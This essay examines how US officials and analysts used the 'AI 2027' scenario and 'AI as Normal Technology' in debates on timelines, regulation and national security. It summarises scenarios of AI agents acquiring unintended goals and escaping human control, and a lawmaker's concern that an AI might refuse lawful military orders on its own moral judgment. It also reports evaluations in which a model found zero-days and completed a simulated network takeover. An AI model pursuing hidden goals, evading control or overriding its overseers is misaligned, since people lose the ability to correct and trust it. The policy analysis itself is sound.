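Sacks posted his argument on X on Saturday 9 August, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the full text in a post titled *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks wrote that the "Doomer narratives" had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that the opposite was happening. In his account, the best models were getting similar scores, their developers kept overtaking one another, the models were becoming more specialised, and people still had to tell them what to do.

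He did not mention "AI 2027", and his description only partly fits it. OpenBrain does use its models to build better ones, but its Chinese rival is never far behind, and the "race" ending requires two powerful systems that can strike a bargain. The scenario is still a useful test of his reasoning because it gives a date for each predicted development.

The clustering of scores in August 2025 counts against the view that one company would have broken away by then. "AI 2027" has AI agents improving gradually through 2025 and 2026, with no break from that pace until 2027. In autumn 2027, it has DeepCent only two months behind OpenBrain, which by then is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, two months would contain more than eight years of progress, so the gap in ability could become enormous even if the gap in time stayed small.

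Clustering suggests that good methods spread quickly between companies, which makes it less likely that a single company will end up with all the power. But it doesn't settle Sacks's question of whether there will be an intelligence explosion, because several companies could go through one at about the same time. Benchmarks also compare released models, whereas in "AI 2027" the most important models are used inside the company.

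Sacks wrote that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" once a company achieves a rapid take-off. That seems right, since a model improving itself very fast would be hard to catch. But the leapfrogging shows only that no company had achieved a rapid take-off by August 2025, and nobody involved in "AI 2027" had claimed that one had. In the scenario, even OpenBrain's first modest speed-up doesn't come until early 2026.

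Specialisation is even weaker evidence against the forecast in "AI 2027". Sacks noted that models were developing different personalities, modes and strengths in coding and maths, rather than one model becoming all-knowing. But "AI 2027" depends on models being strong at coding. Specialisation would weaken its argument only if a model that wrote excellent code stayed bad at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. That was an open question in 2025, and Sacks did not raise it.

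He wrote that models were "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning that people set their goals. An intelligence explosion does not require models to choose their own goals. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain gives its models the goal of improving AI, and they pursue it. The danger comes later, from goals that Agent-4 has picked up in training without anyone intending it.

Sacks also said that people had to give a model context, prompt it heavily, check its output and repeat these steps before they got anything of business value. This does count against an intelligence explosion. If a researcher has to check every result, research can go no faster than the checking, however many copies of the model are running. No other part of the post identifies something that could stop an explosion from starting. But the point describes the models of August 2025. Companies were working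 hard to reduce the checking, and Sacks gave no reason to think that they would fail.

He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and he did not rule out a few companies coming to control the market. The post describes competition among American AI companies in the summer of 2025 well, but it is weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong, because most of what he described should also have been true if they were right.

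Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion, but they argue from the slow diffusion of AI. If one company had pulled far ahead of the rest in 2026, that would have undermined most of Sacks's argument but very little of theirs. Sacks comes closest to their thinking in his remarks about checking output and his prediction that solving "last mile" problems for customers would require many separate applications.

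Sacks also shared Narayanan and Kapoor's fear of concentrated power. They worry that policies built around superintelligence would leave AI in the hands of a few firms. Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance between a dominant company and the state that led to censorship, and he welcomed competition and openly released models as protection against it. He estimated that open models gave customers 80% to 90% of the capability for 10% to 20% of the cost. His argument parallels "AI as Normal Technology", but his post gives no sign that he had read the essay. He quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan on the balance of power between competing models, and credited him with the idea that AI handles the middle of a task while people handle both ends.

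Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* said the main lesson was that a single model was unlikely to dominate. This conclusion is narrower than Sacks's, and the evidence supports it better.

### Krishnan and the forecasters' dates

Krishnan went further that August, writing on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He seems to have meant that GPT-5 had disproved it, since many users found the model disappointing after the advance publicity.

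Critics objected that the model did not prove this. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, thought OpenAI had overhyped the model and botched the launch, but he considered it a reasonable improvement, roughly in line with the existing trend. A commentator writing as Prinz attributed much of the disappointment to the name. OpenAI had given the name to a cheap, fast model, but could have used it four months earlier for o3, a stronger reasoning model than its predecessors, or a few months later for an unreleased system that had performed at gold-medal level in international mathematics and programming contests. Jack Clark, who had told the House committee in June that extremely powerful AI might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, wrote at the end of August that things still looked well on track.

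If Krishnan meant by "imminent" within six months or a year, GPT-5 was decent evidence for his view, since it gave some idea of what OpenAI had ready to sell. It was much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of the claims made for today's AI, was more careful. In a *New York Times* essay published around the same time, he wrote that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". His own estimate was between eight and fifteen years, which a government could still reasonably regard as soon.

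Krishnan was attacking a belief held by many people, including the heads of several AI companies, and did not single out "AI 2027". He later responded to its lead author.

The "AI 2027" forecasters had called 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, which is different from saying that AGI would probably arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2025 and 2026 together, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. 2027 is the most likely year, but the total probability does not pass 50% until 2029, which is the median. The "AI 2027" forecasters' own medians were somewhat later than 2027 when they published, and they said so in a footnote on the scenario's front page. That spring, Kokotajlo told Douthat that his guess was by then 2028.

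The discrepancy exists partly because a draft of "AI 2027" was finished in December 2024 and then revised for months. After a critic writing as titotal identified mistakes in the model behind its dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed to fix most of them and paid the critic $500. They still maintained the weaker claim that superhuman coders by 2027 were "a serious possibility".

This is a fair defence of the forecast but a less convincing defence of its presentation. "AI 2027" has a year in its title, tells its story month by month, and gives the later medians only in a footnote. A busy official would naturally have read it as predicting AGI in 2027.

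In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had pushed back their estimates. They now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote on X, adding that his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. OpenAI was still trying to automate AI research, the step on which the scenario depends. The same article quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and might "totally fail" to meet it.

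Krishnan noticed the change of date. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was "frankly pissed" that someone had sold him "a bill of goods". Marcus had panned the scenario from the beginning, so his own feelings may have influenced the description. But if he reported the reaction accurately, a White House official was criticizing "AI 2027" by name.

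Krishnan's feeling of having been cheated is harder to see as a change of mind, because he had already declared imminent AGI disproved in August. People who feel cheated have usually believed what they were told, so he might have taken the scenario seriously in the spring and given up on it over the summer. That would be evidence of real influence followed by disillusionment, but showing it would require some record of what he thought in April or May.

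Marcus went further in the same piece, writing that many of the scenario's talking points had turned up in Washington and that the United States had built its "entire national policy" around the expectation of AGI. He gave no example of a decision that rested on that expectation. The Action Plan is the most obvious candidate, but Trump commissioned it before the scenario came out. A week after the plan's release, Kratsios said existential risk was a minor part of it, and ten days later Sacks denied that a take-off was under way. Hopes of AGI do explain some of the enormous spending on data centres, at least among the companies paying for most of it. Officials, though, often cited jobs, exports and competition with China as reasons to support construction.

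The new dates also gave officials less support than they might have wanted. A forecast of superintelligence in 2034 still puts it only about eight years away. That is closer to Marcus's view than to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. A government that would need several years to hire experts and write rules could not safely treat the later forecast as a reason to wait.

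In April 2026 the forecasters shortened their estimates again. The estimates had moved in both directions within a few months, which mainly shows how uncertain they were. It would have been better not to rely so heavily on either change. Anyone who had treated the longer dates as refuting "AI 2027" should, by the same reasoning, have treated the shorter ones as partly vindicating it. The uncertainty was also a reason to have some plan for AGI arriving early.

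### Kratsios on adoption and hypothetical harms

Kratsios made fewer predictions than his colleagues, but he put the argument about diffusion into official speeches. "Adoption remains the critical bottleneck," he said in New Delhi in February 2026 (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He thought adoption in the United States was held back because people did not trust AI enough and companies did not know what rules they would face. Poorer countries also lacked money and technical skills, so he announced new financing and a program to send American volunteers abroad to help governments use AI.

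Kratsios had made a similar argument to the House subcommittee in January. Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, asked him about a bill to standardise what developers publish about their model evaluations. He replied that there was "an unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models, the most capable ones. He said most industries would use smaller models, adapted to a particular job with data that the big models had never seen, and he wanted NIST to help a bank or a hospital work out whether such a model was good enough.

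Much of this fits "AI as Normal Technology", whose example of the sepsis tool shows why a hospital needs that kind of help. "AI 2027" implies the opposite of Kratsios's view, because in its scenario a handful of frontier models determine the outcome.

Even the administration's most ambitious AI project had a fairly gradual target. Kratsios told the subcommittee that the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to use AI in scientific research, aimed to double the output of American research and development in a decade. That is about 7% a year. He called the mission the most transformational leap that science had ever seen and hoped it would cut some research from years to days. But the overall target implies that laboratories, budgets and experiments would still limit what AI can do.

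Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption is often sensible, especially where mistakes could kill people, and they expect it to continue. Kratsios, however, saw slow adoption as a problem that governments should fix. He accepted in Delhi that some regulation was necessary to earn the public's trust, but warned that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" would protect big companies from competition and shut developing countries out. Narayanan and Kapoor also propose duties that he did not take up in these appearances, such as protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

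None of this shows that Kratsios had read "AI as Normal Technology". He did not mention the essay, its authors or "AI 2027" at CSIS, before the subcommittee or in Delhi, and Sacks did not mention the essay or its authors on X. Some of Kratsios's ideas are older than the essay. He traced the export programme to his time in the first Trump administration, when he travelled the world trying to persuade ministers to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and found that the United States had no comparable package to offer them. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, noted at the hearing that Kratsios had already developed regulatory principles for private AI companies and led American work on AI recommendations at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. His argument does resemble "AI as Normal Technology", but on this evidence he arrived at it separately, having held similar views for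 years.

Kratsios came closest to being asked about the "AI 2027" scenario at the same hearing, when George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how he was thinking about recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. Whitesides said he was generally enthusiastic about AI but thought it irresponsible not to have a plan for this. Kratsios replied that the government should fund researchers working on the problem, but that trying to regulate "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way" could do more harm than good.

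The first half of that answer is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since research reduces uncertainty. The second half depends on someone demonstrating the harm in time, which in "AI 2027" requires a leaked memo. A government that wanted proof before it regulated would have to test the most capable models itself or require companies to report what they found. Kratsios supported voluntary standards and some government testing, but he did not tell Whitesides what result would persuade him to act.

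## 2025 to early 2026: how think tanks and security analysts used the two works

White House officials argued for faster AI adoption without citing Narayanan and Kapoor. Policy analysts name their sources more often, and by the end of May 2025 one analyst had used "AI as Normal Technology" to argue that the government should regulate the biggest cloud companies.

### A named use that called for more regulation

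Asad Ramzanali (2025), of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, made this case in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, a short talk for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. He credited Narayanan and Kapoor with the view that AI is a normal technology, said he agreed with it, and offered it as a useful starting point for people who did not.

He began with competition against China. He said America's past technological lead had come from research funding, immigration, startups, wide access to technology and a tradition of regulated capitalism, whereas most people assumed that winning meant bigger data centres. Federal spending on non-defence research had fallen by 10% the year before, in the same week that China announced a 10% increase.

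He then divided the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Public debate was mostly about chips at the bottom and problems such as deepfakes at the top. He thought people were neglecting the cloud layer, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the market. These companies also design chips, build models and invest in other AI firms, and he said they were already allocating computing power to those firms ahead of startups.

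His precedent was the railroads, which controlled 90% of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century. First the states and then Congress passed laws against discriminatory pricing. He listed three remedies for cloud computing. Interoperability rules would let customers combine or switch between rival services. Non-discrimination rules would stop a cloud company from favouring a firm it partly owned. Structural separation would keep one company from owning businesses in several layers at once.

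Narayanan and Kapoor share Ramzanali's worry about concentration, though their answer relies more on encouraging competition. "AI as Normal Technology" probably helped Ramzanali present his proposals more than it shaped them. He said his list drew on colleagues' work on regulating networks, platforms and utilities, and he was already writing a paper on how such rules might apply to the cloud.

### The light-touch argument was already there

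Light-touch regulation means relying on existing law and voluntary standards, with few new duties on AI developers. The phrase "normal technology" suits this position because it suggests that existing rules already cover AI. But the think tanks that favoured light regulation had reached that view long before Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology".

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, testified to a House subcommittee five weeks after "AI as Normal Technology" came out. In his written statement, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer (2025) argued that computers and the internet had flourished because Congress let them be "born free". He said that laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products could already deal with harms from AI, and he asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules. He mentioned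 neither the essay nor "AI 2027".

The position predated the essay. In his footnotes, he cites an R Street study of April 2023 on flexible ways to govern AI and an article of May 2024 proposing the moratorium. R Street also sent the White House its advice on the AI Action Plan on 15 March 2025, a month before the essay appeared. The Mercatus Center's *Technology and Innovation* programme similarly argued, on a web page online by May 2024, that governments should generally permit experiments with new technologies by default. The essay could at most add the support of two computer scientists to views these institutes already held.

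Scepticism about superintelligence in policy circles also predated "AI as Normal Technology". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had published O'Shaughnessy's *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023) nineteen months before the essay.

To argue that heavy regulation would slow the country's growth, Thierer cited a 2021 report on whether advanced AI could drive explosive economic growth and a 2023 review of the arguments that it could. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that literature. If AI did cause growth on that scale, the prediction in "AI as Normal Technology" of gradual change over decades would be wrong. One footnote does not prove that Thierer expected explosive growth, but it shows that someone can want light regulation without believing that AI is normal in the essay's sense, and might even want it because the expected gains are so large.

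The two groups had some contact. Narayanan and Kapoor thank the policy writer Dean Ball for comments on a draft. On 3 April 2025, eleven days before "AI as Normal Technology" was published, Ball published an article with Thierer and Greg Lukianoff on how state AI rules threatened innovation and free speech. But Narayanan and Kapoor also thank people who take rapid AI progress much more seriously, such as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, so the list is evidence that they consulted widely but little evidence of who agreed with whom.

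### How far "light-touch" describes the essay's advice

Much of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay would please an opponent of AI regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject licences and bans on open models, and they distrust rules that require officials to predict harms. They use Marchant and Stevens's four approaches to governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution, which apply before a product is in use, and liability and resilience, which apply mostly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly because its risks are hard to work out in advance. They think liability suits it better, though the cause of a harm is often unclear and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

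They also give examples of rules that would get in the way. A law that classed all AI in insurance as high-risk would put the same burden on a system that decides claims and one that turns scanned forms into text. Another law might recognise only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not. A company that developed a good way for staff to supervise thousands of automated decisions without checking each one might then face the same obligations as a company with no supervision, so it would have little reason to develop one.

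But "AI as Normal Technology" says that none of these examples is an argument against regulation, and it calls the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff". Some rules speed up adoption. A 2000 US law made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear requirements for small drones, and the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Thierer used the same period of internet history to argue for leaving companies alone.

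"AI as Normal Technology" also proposes duties that advocates of light-touch regulation might well resist. Companies would have to follow transparency rules and report adverse events, much as drug makers report side effects. Researchers who investigate AI systems would get legal protection. Because news publishers have little power to bargain with AI companies, the essay suggests mandatory negotiation overseen by a regulator. It also calls for public funding for worker training, AI literacy, open government data and a more reliable electricity grid. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add auditing to the measures that people on either side of the debate could accept. They complain that the federal government has taken no concrete action on auditing, transparency or safe harbours for safety research.

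"Light-touch" is therefore a fair label for the objections in "AI as Normal Technology" but a poor one for its recommendations. An official could accurately cite the essay against a licensing regime for AI models, but citing it against a disclosure law would reverse its position. A Jotwell reviewer made a similar distinction, writing that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI causes now, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

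In their follow-up to "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience, unlike restrictions on what companies may release, "does not impose costs on AI companies". That is true of bug bounties and better screening of synthetic DNA orders, but not quite of everything the original essay counts as resilience, because companies must have staff write transparency reports and answer auditors. These costs are small compared with those of a ban on releasing a model, but the sentence makes Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat easier to misread, and a lobbyist could quote it against the essay's own proposals.

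### Adoption and resilience

Other analysts wanted the government to do more, mainly by helping people use AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that the United States should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon" rather than the sprint that national security circles picture, which ends when one country produces AGI, probably within a few years. Most of the paper sets out a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy. Trey Herr had read the Action Plan's first pillar similarly.

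The argument closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's, but a strategist in Washington could have taken it directly from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technology affects the balance of power. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argued that countries differ greatly in how well they spread inventions through their economies, and that these differences strongly affect their growth and power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the book and thank Ding for comments on their draft.

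The essay is also more cautious about the government's own use of AI than a race strategy would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and they call many of the AI uses at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office of Trump's second term, dubious. But they also warn that people already ask chatbots about complicated tax and welfare rules, and that if agencies never offer a good service of their own, private companies will end up doing that work with less accountability.

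Resilience also had advocates at RAND. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) uses four intermediate scenarios with different levels of cost from AI risks to argue that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound over time into a decisive competitive edge. He lists steps that individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government could take. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience mainly because nobody knows which future is coming. Jackson's argument might appeal more to a member of Congress who sees AI as a contest with China, since it offers a competitive reason to fund hospital cybersecurity.

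Jackson's phrase "a world of normal AI accidents" may refer to the essay, but it could just as easily echo *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book on why complex systems fail. The word "normal" is too common to establish a named use by itself. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six types of national AI strategy and finish with several "no-regret" steps. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same term for policies that help whatever happens with AI, but planners who deal with uncertainty use it often, so this is also a parallel argument.

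### Security readers had heard about 2027 before

People in national security had already seen a forecast of AGI by 2027 ten months before Kokotajlo and colleagues published theirs. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, released "Situational Awareness", a book-length argument that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Two months later the legal and security site Lawfare published a reply, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), which said the forecast depended on several leaps of faith: that GPT-4 was about as capable as a bright high-school student, that models could reason, that developers would not run short of good training data, and that someone would stop models from making things up.

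Some of the technical evidence is now out of date. Kannegieter pointed out that the best AI score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, was 43%, against an average of 84% for people. In *Claude Opus 5*, the ARC Prize Foundation (July 2026) verified a score of 97.5% for that model on the original version of the test. That result does not settle his other objections, and it has little bearing on his worry that a research system that invents even a small share of its findings would build further work on them.

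His argument about policy depends less on the state of AI in 2024. He wrote that leaders who believe a contest for survival will be over in three years can justify almost anything to win it. His examples were nationalising the laboratories, limiting the role of foreign researchers and banning some large models. With another decade, governments would have time for safety research and building trust between countries, and the desperate measures would be unnecessary.

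"AI 2027" contains some of what Kannegieter feared, since in the ending that most people survive, the President takes computing power away from private companies. A reader who accepts the scenario's dates could reasonably think this prudent. Kannegieter would answer that the case for it depends on those dates, so officials should be very sure of them before acting. But waiting to be sure uses up time that can't be recovered if the early dates turn out to be right.

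Some analysts continued to resist the idea of a short, decisive race after "AI 2027" came out. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* questions the conventional view that the AI arms race will define the century and could be over as early as 2030, and argues for American restraint.

### "AI 2027" as a planning scenario

The clearest use of "AI 2027" by name outside the United States is in a Canadian report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), which lists Kokotajlo and colleagues' work first among seven examples of studies that use AI scenarios. The report summarizes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on how AI might affect national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Ontario, held the workshop with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security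 and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

The workshop took place on 26 March 2025, eight days before "AI 2027" appeared, so the published scenario cannot have shaped the discussion. It may have affected how the two researchers wrote the report afterwards, but they cite it in a footnote with six other studies, which is slight evidence of influence. They also note that the report does not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations. The citation shows that the two researchers knew of the scenario, but not that Canadian officials used it.

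In the report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask of each scenario, "What if they occurred?", and set aside which is most likely. They combine five possible paths for AI to 2030, from a stall to exponential progress, with whether people can control the systems and how many developers are at the frontier. This produces five scenarios. If progress stalls, they recommend that governments promote adoption and strengthen cyberdefence. If advanced AI stops short of AGI, they recommend managing economic disruption and coordinating regulation. For the other three scenarios, which involve superintelligence, they recommend international cooperation against different dangers: a war between two powers that both control such systems, a global tyranny under one power, or systems that nobody controls.

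Both endings of "AI 2027" fit into this scheme. The "race" ending is the case in which nobody has control. The "slowdown" ending looks much like the case of a single power, because a small committee controls the most capable AI in the world. Readers who see that as the happy ending might be surprised that the scheme includes a similar outcome among the security risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place in the Canadian scheme, because none of its three variables is how fast society adopts AI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota remark that if AI froze at its 2026 level, people would still spend years putting it to use, as they did with electricity, but they say this about a future in which progress has stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that change would be gradual even if the methods kept improving quickly. A planner who used the scheme would not consider that possibility.

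Treating "AI 2027" as one scenario among several also makes its dates less important. When Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their estimates in January 2026, Krishnan felt cheated, as a reader who had taken the work as a prediction would. A planner who had used it to consider how the government would respond if a laboratory automated its own research had less reason to feel that way, because the question was still worth asking for 2030 or 2034. This use is more modest than Kokotajlo and colleagues intended, but it may also last longer.

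In the report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and say they may have only one or two. They recommend that nobody develop such systems until a legitimate process has judged the risk to the world tolerable. "AI 2027" makes no recommendations, and Narayanan and Kapoor advise nearly the opposite.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, companies or countries and decide what to do as a crisis unfolds. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 of these exercises while writing "AI 2027" and used them as a source for the scenario, so they are evidence of how it was written rather than how anyone received it. The number of exercises also doesn't show whether serving officials took part or did anything differently afterwards.

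RAND has published more about its own separate series, called Day After AGI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis, and had to recommend how the US government should respond.

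A second exercise in the series, Two Moonshots, bears on how officials might react to a work like "AI 2027". Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Players who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

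This gives some support to Kannegieter's warning that short deadlines lead people to extreme measures. But the players were not randomly assigned their beliefs, so those who already preferred forceful action may have been quicker to see a first-mover advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear this kind of result. In their follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they name bypassing normal government processes as one of three features that make an intervention "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify. The other two are acting on harms nobody has yet demonstrated and restricting people who are not directly responsible for those harms.

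Other RAND work combined contingency planning with adoption. Mitre (2025) testified in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that the people who would use AI in the field needed the computing power and networks to experiment with it, and that the government should have plans ready in case humans lost control of an AI system or China unexpectedly pulled ahead. Both events happen or nearly happen in "AI 2027", but they are also the first two that most security planners would think of. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* starts, like Narayanan and Kapoor, from the fact that nobody can know how AI will develop. It recommends that governments prepare for the hardest future, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that suit any future.

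Security analysts disagreed about where the greatest danger lay. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which RAND commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, debate whether it comes from the confusing period before anyone has AGI or from the race itself. By March 2026, some of the people who had run the exercises were trying to calm the argument. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) proposed two aims that the opposing camps might share: people should keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and rival powers should keep relations stable enough to make that possible.

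### The AI Now Institute's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, thinks this debate helps the wrong people. It argues that the promise of AGI "gives governments an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI systems already affect the public profoundly. Companies use the promise to attract investment, and politicians can use it to put off difficult work. The institute gives the example of climate change. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had argued that people were not organised to solve the problem and that AGI had the best chance of doing so. His argument made climate change a reason to build more data centres, even though they contribute to it.

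The institute makes the same charge against people who warn about existential risk. It says their descriptions of AI as all-powerful make flawed products look more impressive and strengthen the idea that the United States must keep a dangerous technology away from China. It blames this thinking for increasingly aggressive export controls. It also complains that the debate has narrowed to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, which leaves out most of what a government might want to do about AI at work or in public services.

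AI Now cites Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter essay of 1 May 2025, "AGI Is Not a Milestone", when it says that researchers have yet to agree with the companies' claims about AGI. Its priorities also follow naturally from "AI as Normal Technology", which says that if AI is normal, discrimination, job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophe. R Street and AI Now want nearly opposite things from Congress, but each could quote parts of the essay to support its position.

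The complaint about attention has some basis. Prospect, a British magazine, contrasted "AI as Normal Technology" with Kokotajlo's warnings and called it important but "much less hyped". The June 2025 House hearing also fits the point about an arms race, though most of the members probably already saw AI as a race.

The claim that AGI gives governments an excuse is harder to support. To prove it, the AI Now Institute would need a case in which officials dropped or delayed a measure on present harms because they expected AGI to arrive and change everything. Its evidence shows only that officials under Biden believed AGI was coming and that both administrations helped American companies race towards it. If belief in imminent AGI had been the main thing holding the government back, the White House's attitude to regulation should have changed once Sacks and Krishnan rejected that belief in August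 2025, but Kratsios was still warning against early regulation the following January.

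## March to June 2026: more capable models test the light-touch position

The White House's attitude began to shift after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company would not release it to the public. Eight weeks later President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine such models before outside partners received them.

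### What Mythos showed

Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not know about. The company claimed to have found them in every major operating system and web browser, according to a May letter from Bob Latta (2026), an Ohio Republican, and 34 other House members. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic made its announcement. The company also said the model could write exploits, code that uses a flaw to break into a system, and could help people without expertise find serious flaws.

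The UK government's AI Security Institute independently checked the company's claims about Mythos and described the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

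The institute also ran a longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

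The simulated company was easy to attack because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model could breach well-defended ones.

By May, the institute had tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with eight months in its November estimate. Both new models exceeded that trend. It was unclear whether they had started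 a faster trend, partly because the institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed hardest for a response. According to a *Politico* report cited by Frazier (2026) in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, he worried that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. In "AI 2027", officials who see a powerful new model also care most about its cyberwarfare capabilities. But Bessent had reason to worry about banks even without the scenario, because he had just learned that software could find security holes in every major browser.

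### The roundtable and the letter

On 16 April, nine days after the announcement, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report that appeared in Newsday and on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes members with very different worries. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive government data. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop the American military from using lethal force because it had judged the action immoral.

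Many members were anxious about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously, because people needed to know much more about how the models work. Mark Beall had told the China committee in 2025 that the race to superintelligence could only be survived. This time he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security.

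The members made no joint request. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put up common-sense guardrails, and imagined the house on fire ten years later. Neither "AI 2027" nor "AI as Normal Technology" appears in the news report, though a story that short could easily leave out a passing reference.

The letter to Cairncross on 13 May was more practical. It had 35 signatories from both parties, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) counted 32. They included Moolenaar, Moran, Khanna and Krishnamoorthi from the 2025 China hearing, and Whitesides, who had asked Kratsios about AI systems that build better AI systems. They wanted Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together to deal with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Someone had to check the reports, remove duplicates, decide which were urgent and keep the details from attackers while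 software makers prepared fixes.

Latta and his colleagues made seven requests in all. They wanted the government to identify the software that everything else depends on, without publishing a map of targets. They asked for help for the volunteers who maintain free software and for infrastructure operators with old equipment and few security staff. They also wanted rules on who could see dangerous findings and a voluntary scheme to give vetted defenders early access to powerful models. They asked Cairncross to tell Congress which laws stood in the way, and requested a briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

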